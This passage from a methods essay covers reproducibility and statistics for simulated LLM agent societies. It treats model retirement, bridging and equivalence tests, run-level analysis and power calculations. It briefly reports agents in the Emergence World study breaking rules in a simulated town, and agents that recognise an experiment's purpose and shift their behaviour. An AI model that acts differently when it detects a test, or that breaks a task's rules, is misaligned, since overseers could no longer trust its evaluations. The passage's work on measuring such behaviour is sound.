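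They add that a memorised script cannot explain how a few committed agents overturned an established convention, or why Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one without outside influence. They accept that leakage is a problem for other games. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices.

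The reply rebuts the claim that the models had memorised the outcome. It is less effective against the weaker criticism that the agents had learned only the local habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure. In that case, population-wide agreement would still emerge from their interactions, but it would provide little evidence on whether people form conventions for the same reasons. Even then, the agents would not differ completely from people, since Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than other people do.

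An agent can know a theory without acting on it, so the better test is to hide the theory and see whether behaviour changes. Zhou and colleagues did this in the experiment on friends and enemies, where agents often cited Heider's balance theory in their reasoning when the purpose was visible. Hiding the purpose lowered the share of balanced relationships by 26%, while replacing the list of relationships with a discussion had almost no effect by itself. Agents' recognition of the theory therefore seems to have driven much of the result in that experiment.

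A safety researcher can worry less about where a habit comes from, because a deployed model is still shaped by its training data. Whether agents recognize the experiment still matters if they behave well in a famous game but differently in an office with the same incentives and without the familiar payoffs. Zhou and colleagues assessed 34 studies and found that five models guessed a study's purpose from its instructions 47.6% of the time.

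### Is any method free of this?

One objection to this testing is that the results of every empirical method depend on how it is set up. Older simulations are sensitive to their starting values, and studies with human subjects are sensitive to who takes part and how researchers phrase the questions. If this sensitivity does not disqualify those methods, it is unclear why it should disqualify simulated societies.

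Ye and colleagues agree with the premise but reply that other fields have routines for dealing with sensitivity, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices, while research on agent societies has few. They also argue that prompts create a new difficulty because they can be varied endlessly, with effects that are hard to foresee. The contrast between persona layout and memory layout supports this second point. A modeller who changes the growth rate of the fish in a traditional simulation knows that she has changed something about the lake, but she may not expect a change in prompt layout to affect the results.

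The reply's evidence is mixed, since several edits had little effect and one model barely reacted to an edit that greatly changed the behavior of two others. It also does not show that simulated societies are more fragile than other methods. Sensitivity to an edit is not always a fault. Calling the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation, but it also changed the situation in a way that could influence people. The researchers therefore separate changes to what a claim is about, which limit where the claim holds, from changes that should be irrelevant to it. They build this distinction into a reporting card.

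This boundary moves when a claim is about the agents themselves. An operator who deploys GPT-5.2 with bullet-list personas needs to know how agents with bullet-list personas behave, and 30 runs of exactly that setup are good evidence about it. Tidying the prompt or changing the model makes that evidence doubtful, because the runs tested a different setup.

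## What happens to a result when the model is updated or withdrawn?

A simulated society can change even if its operator keeps the prompts the same, because the company that hosts the model may change it. Earlier runs are evidence about the new version only if it behaves like the old one, and nobody knows whether it does until someone tests it.

### How a hosted model changes

A program selects a hosted model by name. Some names refer to a *model snapshot*, a dated, fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Others, such as gpt-4o, are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. Google Cloud has aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends dated names because the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice.

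The output from a model with a dated name can still change, because providers can update the software between the researcher's program and the weights, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. If a new filter blocked threats, for example, a simulated town might seem to have become more peaceful.

When a provider shuts a model down, requests usually fail and the researcher notices. The change is harder to notice when the provider redirects requests to another model. At noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026, xAI retired several models, including both variants of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models in Emergence World. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests under those two names now go to Grok 4.3, with low reasoning effort for one variant and none for the other, and customers do not need to change their code. A fifteen-day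 simulation that started on 8 May would have switched models on day 8. If its log recorded only the requested name, the clearest sign of the switch might be a change in the bill, since Grok 4.3 has different prices.

A run in which the model is updated in the second week belongs to neither the old condition nor the new one, and an apparent tipping point that week could simply be an effect of the update. To detect such changes, a researcher can ask the model a fixed set of short questions every day, outside the simulation, and track how often it gives each answer. This would catch a large change but could miss one that appears only after certain interaction histories, like the letter preferences in the naming game.

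Results can change abruptly when a model is updated. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested GPT models on predicting properties of materials, and an endpoint change on 20 November 2024 shifted the root-mean-square error by nearly half a unit within a day.

### Retirement dates

Many of the models in the agent-society literature have gone or will go soon. The dates below come from xAI's notice, the current list at OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*:

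| Model | Study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ashery and colleagues' naming game | Retired on 28 October 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Emergence World | Name leads to Grok 4.3 since 15 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks | Shutdown date 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | Emergence World | Shutdown date 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Flint and colleagues' large populations | Shutdown date 14 January 2027 |
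| GPT-4.1-mini | Shimao and colleagues' committees | Shutdown date 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Emergence World; Downes and colleagues' rebuilt naming game | No retirement announced by mid-October 2026 |

Akkil and colleagues warn that exact reproduction depends on the vendors, and say they will document the closest successor to any retired model. Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable in the month their paper came out, so they needed a successor almost immediately.

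OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Preview versions can get much less. OpenAI mentions two weeks as an example, and a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* gives two weeks as the minimum. A single run of Emergence World takes 15 days, one day longer than that. Google shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro 111 days after releasing it.

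The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic notes that Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Claude models. A developer in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found a retirement date on one Google platform and none on another. A methods section should therefore name the platform as well as the snapshot.

The largest count of affected research comes from medicine. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the model had already retired when the paper appeared or was due to retire within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third came out after its retirement. The 41.6% figure is already out of date because they treated GPT-4o as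 having no retirement date. GPT-4o accounts for 15% of the mentions, so OpenAI's October announcement could raise the figure to as much as 56%. The count does not include silent updates.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That promise does not guarantee public access, and Anthropic says the cost of providing it grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026 but remains available to paying users of the chat service and on request through the API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic does not promise the same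 for later models. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

### What open weights fix

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can keep them indefinitely, and no provider can redirect her requests to a different model. If she also publishes the exact file version, others can use the same weights, but they still need to know how she ran the model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) recommends stating the quantization level, meaning how coarsely the weights are rounded to save memory, because one model name can cover several quantized versions. The graphics processor and the software that runs the model also matter, because both affect rounding during computation.

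These benefits disappear if the researcher rents an open model from a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The provider began retiring the models five days later, and by mid-August ten of the fifteen were gone, including models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which publish weights for many of their models. Researchers can in principle set up a model again elsewhere if its weights are public, although the new server may round numbers differently.

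### A warning from 2023

The best-known early study of version changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had only switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability. Chen and colleagues later tested a mixture of prime and composite numbers and reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

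They also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The critics pointed out that the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The test counted this as a failure and did not check whether the code itself was correct.

Both objections apply to agent societies. If a new version of the model formats its answers differently and the simulation records unreadable replies as "defect", the agents will seem less cooperative than before. Anyone comparing versions therefore needs to check how often each one produces unreadable replies before interpreting differences in behaviour.

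### Cooperation from one version to the next

More recent evidence comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He tested 25 models on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen mostly small models played against each other and against copies of themselves, five times per combination, so successive versions of a small model met the same set of opponents. Their cooperation rates changed greatly:

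| Product line | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mini models | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

A researcher comparing the oldest versions would have concluded that OpenAI's small models cooperate far more than Google's, but one comparing the newest versions would have concluded the opposite. Running more replicates would only have made either researcher more confident.

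Affonso overstates the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models. His headline figure, a fall to 1.5%, compares a mini model with GPT-5 nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. He also warns that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but by his own figures defection rises from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 nano's.

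Not every update changes behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 56.3% of final rounds and Opus 4.6 in 56.9%, and the overall cooperation rates of Anthropic's four larger models ranged from 69.0% to 71.5%. These models played each combination only once, against fixed programs, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. The small models faced different opponents, so comparing the two groups is also risky.

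*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot and end the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Models from the same family behaved differently, and the choice of model appeared to matter more than the game version or prompt type.

All of these are games for one or two agents, and differences between individual agents can grow or reverse in a group. There is some evidence about groups from Ashery and colleagues' naming game, in which Llama 2 populations took longer to agree than Llama 3 or 3.1 populations. But this is one simple game, so it gives little idea of how much a more complex society would change after an update.

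### Four models are four observations

Repeated runs of one model snapshot are the right observations for a claim about that snapshot, but for a claim about language-model societies in general, each model counts as one observation. A study that runs four models 30 times each therefore has 120 runs but only four observations for the general claim.

If models differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ and runs of one model with $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the variance of the average over $k$ independently chosen models with $n$ runs each is

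$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{kn}.$$

As with different versions of a setup, extra runs shrink only the second term. The persona-layout test in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* found gaps of about 76, 77, 36 and 1 percentage points in its four models. The average is 47.5, but with only four observations, the usual 95% interval for the average across models runs from −10 to 105. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so the impossible upper end is a sign that four models can establish little about models in general, although the finding for GPT-5.2 remains solid.

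Even this calculation assumes that the models are independent. Versions from one company often share training data and methods, so a second version adds less information than an unrelated model would. If a sample has $m$ models from each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models of the same family, the $k$ models are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight models from two families, four from each, with a correlation of 0.8, count as about 2.4. Anthropic's four larger models, with cooperation rates within 2.5 points of each other, may be close to a single observation on that measure. OpenAI's models spread from 1.5% to 53.7%, so the correlation is not the same in every family.

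Researchers choose models for their price or convenience, not at random, and they cannot sample models that do not exist yet. If a result holds in several unrelated model families and across several generations, there is some reason to expect it in the next model, but a confidence interval calculated from the tested models does not measure the uncertainty of that prediction.

### Testing the old version against the new one

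While both versions are still available, a researcher can run a *bridging study*, which repeats the same conditions on the old and new versions to estimate how much the result has changed. OpenAI recommends that customers do something similar by sending representative requests to both models and comparing the outputs, latency and cost. Single requests cannot show how a group will behave, so a bridging study of a society needs complete runs.

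Suppose the original claim was that discussion helps agents preserve a lake. The change in that effect is

$$\Delta = (p_{\text{new, talk}} - p_{\text{new, silent}}) - (p_{\text{old, talk}} - p_{\text{old, silent}}),$$

where each $p$ is the share of runs in which the lake survives. In an invented example with 20 runs per combination, the lake survives in 16 runs with discussion and 8 without it on the old version, an effect of 40 points. On the new version it survives in 14 and 9, an effect of 25 points. The estimated change is −15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −56 to +26.

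The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes −40, which would mean that discussion no longer helps at all. The study was too small to tell whether anything had changed. A nonsignificant result is not proof that nothing changed, because the fewer runs a study has, the more likely it is to miss a real change.

An *equivalence test* removes this reward for small studies. Before the first run, the researcher sets a margin, the largest change that would leave her conclusion intact. If she waited until she had seen the results, she could always pick a margin wide enough to pass. After the runs, she computes a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ and declares the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure tests each end of the margin separately at 5%. With a margin of 15 points,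 the invented study fails the test because its interval runs from −49 to +19.

Showing equivalence can take many runs. If the new version behaved exactly like the old one in this example, she would need about 305 runs per combination, or 1,220 in total, for an 80% chance of passing. If she cared only about how often the lake survives with discussion, 122 runs on each version would be enough. Outcomes that vary little need fewer runs. The number of comments in Tomašević and colleagues' forum differed by about 5% between runs, so half a dozen runs per version could establish equivalence within 10%.

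An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes "negative flips", tasks on which a new version does worse although its overall score has improved. If the lake's survival rate fell by 30 percentage points both with and without discussion, $\Delta$ would be zero even though the new society would be much more dangerous. The researcher should therefore report the survival rate in each condition alongside the change in the effect.

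A researcher cannot always keep the settings the same when moving a study to a newer model. Downes and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.7, but Anthropic's models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default. Repeating the study on one of those models would therefore change both the model and the temperature. To separate the two effects, the researcher would also need to run Sonnet 4.6 at its default temperature. Comparing those runs with the original ones would isolate the effect of temperature, and comparing them with the newer model's runs would isolate the effect of the model.

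Once the old model is gone, only its published results remain, and a new run may differ from them because of the model, the hosting software or the researcher's own code. Including one downloaded open model in every study makes the cause easier to identify. If the open model still gives its old result in the new setup but the hosted model does not, the researcher's code is unlikely to be the cause.

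## How many runs does a comparison need, and can more agents replace them?

Any comparison of two conditions, such as a bridging study between two model versions, needs enough runs of each. The number depends on how much the conditions differ and how much runs of the same condition vary. Researchers may be tempted to count agents or actions instead, because runs are expensive and a single run of a ten-agent town produces thousands of logged actions.

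### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The run is the unit of analysis for a comparison of societies, for two reasons. The agents in a run read each other's messages and fish the same lake, so a lucky first month helps all of them. Researchers also apply each condition to a whole run, so if they allow discussion, all ten agents can talk. According to econometric work cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, the choice of clusters depends on how researchers sample and assign conditions, not only on how strongly the observations correlate.

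In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) describes a typical mistake. A student simulates a network once, records a million packet delays and reports a tiny standard error based on a million observations. But those observations all come from a single run. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average delay, and do the statistics on those numbers.

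Other claims need different units. For a study of wording, for example, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the prompt condition as the unit.

Readers of a finished paper can easily miss pseudoreplication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that pseudoreplication does not change the estimate. It does narrow the interval around the estimate and lower the *p-value*, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the conditions were the same.

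*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) analyses the same data twice, once with agents as the observations and once with runs. In each discussion run, eight copies of one model received private briefings and talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. Each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after, and the researchers measured how far its answers had moved. In one scenario, they compared eight such runs with three that had neither briefings nor discussion. The answers moved 0.65 points further in the discussion runs. The p-value was 0.002 with the 88 agents as observations and 0.054 with the 11 runs. Only the first is below the usual 5% threshold, although part of the gap comes from using a different test.

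### What extra agents are worth

Suppose each agent's outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$. The average over the $m$ agents of one run then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the factor in brackets the *design effect*. The correction for models from the same family has the same form. With $k$ runs, the $km$ agents are worth

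$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents, each from a run of its own. For five runs of ten agents at $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 50 agents are worth about 9. As $m$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $k/\rho$, which is 10 here. The table shows what five runs are worth with different numbers of agents:

| Correlation within a run | 10 agents per run | 100 agents per run | 1,000 agents per run | Ceiling |
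|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 251 | 455 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 46 | 49.6 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Extra agents help only when the correlation $\rho$ between agents in the same run is low, and $\rho$ depends on the outcome being measured. In a town where agents decide about a tax without consulting anyone, $\rho$ is zero and every agent counts as a separate observation. When a naming game has ended in agreement, all agents in a run use the same letter, so $\rho$ is 1 and a population of 1,000 provides one observation.

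Zheng and colleagues measured within-run correlations from −0.079 to 0.129 for their questionnaire, far below the 0.5 in the example. A negative correlation means that agents in the same run differ more than agents from different runs, which can happen when they compete. At 0.129, the design effect for eight agents per run is about 1.9, so 64 agents in eight runs would give about as much information as 34 independent agents. But a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of $\rho$. No condition used for these estimates had more than eight runs, and even with eight, an estimate of 0.129 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.5. A questionnaire that each agent answers alone should also show less correlation than a joint result such as a collapsed lake.

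The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that interaction breaks the agents' independence. The main evidence comes from a scenario about community grants, where answers moved by 1.68 points on average with discussion and by 0.76 without it. But an average can rise without the agents in a run becoming more alike. Much of the shift also did not require a partner, since agents that spent the same number of turns writing privately moved by 1.45 points. The correlation within runs measures dependence more directly, and it was small in this experiment. The run is still the right unit of analysis because the researchers switched discussion on or off for whole runs.

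Adding agents can also change the condition being studied. In Flint and colleagues' study, for example, larger GPT-4o populations settled on the favoured word more reliably. A more precise estimate from a larger society may therefore not apply to the original, smaller one.

### Three violations in 8,168 actions

Akkil and colleagues report that the two Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town broke the rules 3 times in 8,168 actions, a rate of 0.037%. If each action were an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.008% to 0.11%, and an operator might conclude that such agents break the rules at most about once in 900 actions.

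Akkil and colleagues did not calculate this interval, and it would not support that conclusion because it covers only the variation among actions in one town with one history. Another run might have no arsonists for a Claude agent to quarrel with, or three. Even a slight correlation between actions in the same run matters when there are so many of them. At $\rho = 0.01$, the design effect is about 83, so the 8,168 actions provide about as much information as 99 independent ones.

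Nobody can work out $\rho$, or the between-run variance, from this run alone. The usual estimate of variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the result of run $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over $n$ runs. With one run, the sum is zero and so is $n-1$, which leaves zero divided by zero. A study with one run per condition can have millions of log entries and still contain no information about how much its result would vary.

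Comparisons inside the town are no more reliable. The Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, about twelve times the Claude agents' rate. If all actions were independent, chance would produce a gap like this less than once in 10,000 comparisons. But one Grok agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten violations, and one Claude agent, Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' violations. The comparison is therefore close to one between two agents in one town.

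### What three, five or thirty runs reveal

With several runs, and outcomes that roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. It is 1.96 for very large samples and grows for small ones, to 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three, because $s$ is itself uncertain. The next table shows how uncertain. Its last column gives the smallest difference between two conditions that a study would detect 80% of the time:

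| Runs per condition | Half-width of the interval for the mean | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 s | 0.5 to 6.3 | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 0.6 to 2.9 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 30 | 0.37 s | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.74 standard deviations |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval, and no later pair of runs narrows it as much. Three runs with similar results don't prove that a society is stable, because the true standard deviation could be six times as large as the one observed (third column).

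Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable. These are sensible defaults, but a comparison with ten runs per condition will fail to detect a difference of one standard deviation about 44% of the time.

### Planning for 80% power

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists.

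Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two conditions, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs, and $n$ the number of runs per condition. The difference between the two observed means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, so

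$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

This formula, known as Lehr's rule, gives 4, 16 and 64 runs per condition for differences of 2, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations. It treats $\sigma$ as known, and correcting for that adds about one run to the unrounded value of $15.7/d^2$. An exact calculation gives 6, 17 and 64, although five runs are nearly enough for the largest difference, with 79% power. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

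Different outcomes of the same simulation can require quite different numbers of runs. Suppose the number of comments on a simulated forum has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean. Detecting a 10% change, which is two standard deviations, then takes six runs per condition. If the standard deviation of toxicity is 11% of its mean, detecting a 10% change in toxicity takes about 20 runs per condition.

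Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for tests of single agents, because a reported improvement of two or three percentage points may be noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes ten runs of the whole benchmark for each agent.

The method's weak point is the standard deviation $\sigma$, which researchers usually estimate from a few pilot runs. After five pilot runs, the true value may lie anywhere between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, and the required number of runs depends on its square. If the pilot suggests 16 runs per condition, the real requirement could be anywhere from 6 to 130. It is safer to plan for a larger standard deviation than the pilot showed.

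Many claims about societies concern how often something happens. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the corresponding formula is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a collapse rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs per condition. Distinguishing 30% from 70% takes between 20 and 30, depending on the test. An operator would care a great deal about a doubled risk of collapse, but none of the live comparisons of complex societies described so far had anywhere near 200 runs per condition.

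### Differences that look too large to test

A researcher might object that only subtle effects need repeated runs and statistical tests, and that the difference between a town with no crimes and one with 683 is clear without a t-test.

Very few runs can be enough when the outcomes of the two conditions do not overlap. Suppose a simulated lake collapses in every run without discussion and in no run with it. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs collapse, and two of them separate the conditions perfectly. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so even the most extreme result cannot reach the 5% threshold. With four runs of each, the p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029.

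Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit. They tested the effect of disabling part of the agents' memory system with three runs per condition, and the p-value was exactly 0.10 in both scenarios. They present the result as exploratory.

Three runs per condition may be a little better than this calculation suggests. If both conditions had a true collapse rate of one half, the probability that all three runs would collapse in one condition and none in the other would be $2 \times (\tfrac{1}{2})^6$, or 3.1%. Any other shared rate would make this result less likely. The exact test gives 10% because it takes the total of three collapses as fixed. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about which calculation is better. A researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results raises her chance of a false alarm, so adding a fourth run to each condition is the simpler solution.

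Earlier runs can also make a large difference convincing. Suppose all 15 runs of one condition collapsed, and then two runs of a new condition survive. If the condition made no difference, the chance that the two survivors would be the two new runs is 1 in 136. The researcher can trust two new runs here because the 15 earlier runs show how little the old condition varies, which she would have to assume if she had only one run of each condition.

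Even when every run collapses without discussion and every run survives with it, four runs per condition do not establish how large the difference is. Four collapses in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of 40%, and four survivals are compatible with a true collapse rate of 60%. The four-run result therefore supports the claim that discussion helps, but not the claim that it prevents collapse.

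### Run numbers in older simulations

Social scientists had this problem long before language models. In a classical *agent-based model*, simple agents follow coded rules, and a random-number generator introduces chance. Researchers usually choose the number of runs either by adding runs until the variance settles or by calculating statistical power in advance.

In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) argue that significance tests are inappropriate for simulations because a researcher can make any difference significant, however trivial, by adding runs. In their procedure, the researcher starts with at least 30 runs and divides the variance of each outcome by its mean. She then adds runs one at a time, recalculating this ratio after each, and stops when it has changed by less than a preset threshold, $\Omega$, for a fixed number of runs in a row.

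For agent societies, this procedure has several weaknesses. The ratio depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the catch in kilograms instead of tons makes it 1,000 times as large, so the same threshold would require more runs. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as some older versions of the method do, avoids this. The researcher can also stop too early when an outcome has a rare second peak. If the lake collapses in 5% of runs, there is a 13% chance that it survives in all of the first 40. The variance would then be zero throughout, and the researcher would stop without having seen a collapse. A settled variance also means only that one more run will hardly change the description of a condition, so the study may still be unable to tell two conditions apart.

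Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, argue for using power analysis to choose the number of runs. They reviewed 75 models published between 2010 and 2013 and judged that 42 had too few runs, 10 had too many, and 4 had about the right number. They could not assess the other 19. Only one article had used power analysis to choose its number of runs. Their judgments depend on effect sizes they had to assume, because the articles did not report them. If the true effects were large, fewer of the models would be underpowered.

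They want simulations to meet a higher standard than experiments with people, with 95% power at a significance level of 1%. For $J$ conditions, they give the approximation

$$n \approx 14.091 \times J^{-0.640} \times ES^{-1.986}$$

for the runs needed in each, where $ES$ is an effect size that equals half of $d$ when there are two conditions. A small effect of 0.1 takes about 875 runs per condition with two conditions and about 310 with ten. The smaller number is enough only to show that some of the ten differ, and finding out which ones takes more. For a comparison of two conditions, the higher standard replaces $16/d^2$ with about $36/d^2$.

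Both proposals come from a field where runs usually need few resources. Lofgren and colleagues worry about researchers who can do too many runs. That concern could apply to a naming game simulated from a stored table, but hardly to a town that takes 15 days per run. A simpler remedy for their complaint about trivial differences is to report the size of the difference with its interval and let readers judge whether it matters. Secchi and Seri justify their standard partly by the few resources that extra runs need, so it is hard to impose on a simulated town.

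Another part of their argument does apply to safety research. The psychologist Jacob Cohen chose the convention of a 5% significance level and 80% power for cases where a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. In a test of whether a new model makes a society more dangerous, a miss may well be worse than a false alarm. Raising the power to 95% while keeping the 5% level takes about $26/d^2$ runs per condition, or 26 instead of 16 for a difference of one standard deviation.

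### Outcomes that are skewed or have two peaks

The intervals and run numbers for means assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and small studies of outcomes with two peaks can violate this assumption badly. Suppose a lake survives the full twelve months in 80% of runs and collapses in month two in the rest. In about half of all three-run studies, the lake will survive every run. The standard deviation will then be zero, so the formula will give an interval of zero width around twelve months.

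For an outcome like this, the researcher can compare the number of runs with each ending using *Fisher's exact test*, which gave the p-values of 0.10 and 0.029. It also works with more than two endings, such as M, Q and no agreement. The more familiar chi-squared test needs an expected count of at least five in every cell of the table, as Krishnamachari notes, and few agent-society studies have enough runs for that.

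If a comparison also considers the time to collapse, it has to account for runs that stopped before the lake collapsed, because their collapse times are unknown. The *log-rank test* does this, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

A *permutation test* suits skewed outcomes, such as a number of violations that is usually small and occasionally very large. The researcher calculates the difference between the two conditions' averages, then reassigns the runs to the conditions in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. In Zheng and colleagues' grant scenario, each of the eight runs with discussion had a larger average shift than any of the five runs without it. Only one of the 1,287 possible assignments gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 0.0008.

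The *Mann–Whitney test* uses ranks, so one extreme run cannot dominate it. This can be a drawback in safety research. For example, one condition might have no violations in six runs and 600 in each of four others, while a second has 200 in each of ten runs. In a random pair of runs, one from each condition, the second has more violations 60% of the time, so its average rank is worse. But the first has the higher average, 240 violations against 200, and all of the disastrous runs. Krishnamachari warns that the test does not even compare medians unless the two distributions have similar shapes. Researchers should compare averages if they care about total harm, or count the runs that exceed a limit if they fear disasters.

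Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, draws new samples from the observed runs to see how much the average varies. It does not assume a bell curve, but it can only reuse values that have already occurred. According to Krishnamachari, its intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than about eight runs. In that case he prefers the t interval if its assumptions are reasonable, and if they are not, he sees no method that would make the analysis reliable.

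Some researchers keep all the agents in the analysis and use standard errors that allow for clustering within runs. These corrections are reliable only with many clusters. *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5% for tests with 11 to 20 clusters. With a dozen runs per condition, calculating one number per run and comparing those numbers is simpler and safer.

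## How many runs would show that a harmful outcome is rare?

Comparing two conditions can show which is more dangerous, but an operator may also need to know that a disaster is rare in the condition she plans to use. One collapse proves that the agents can empty the lake in that setup, but runs without a collapse only put an upper limit on how often collapses could plausibly happen.

### What clean runs rule out

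Call a run clean if the harmful outcome does not occur in it. If the outcome occurs in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the approximation is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

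| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing an outcome with a 5% rate | Chance of missing an outcome with a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | under 0.001% | 5% |

These bounds put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval reaches higher, to 31% after ten clean runs.

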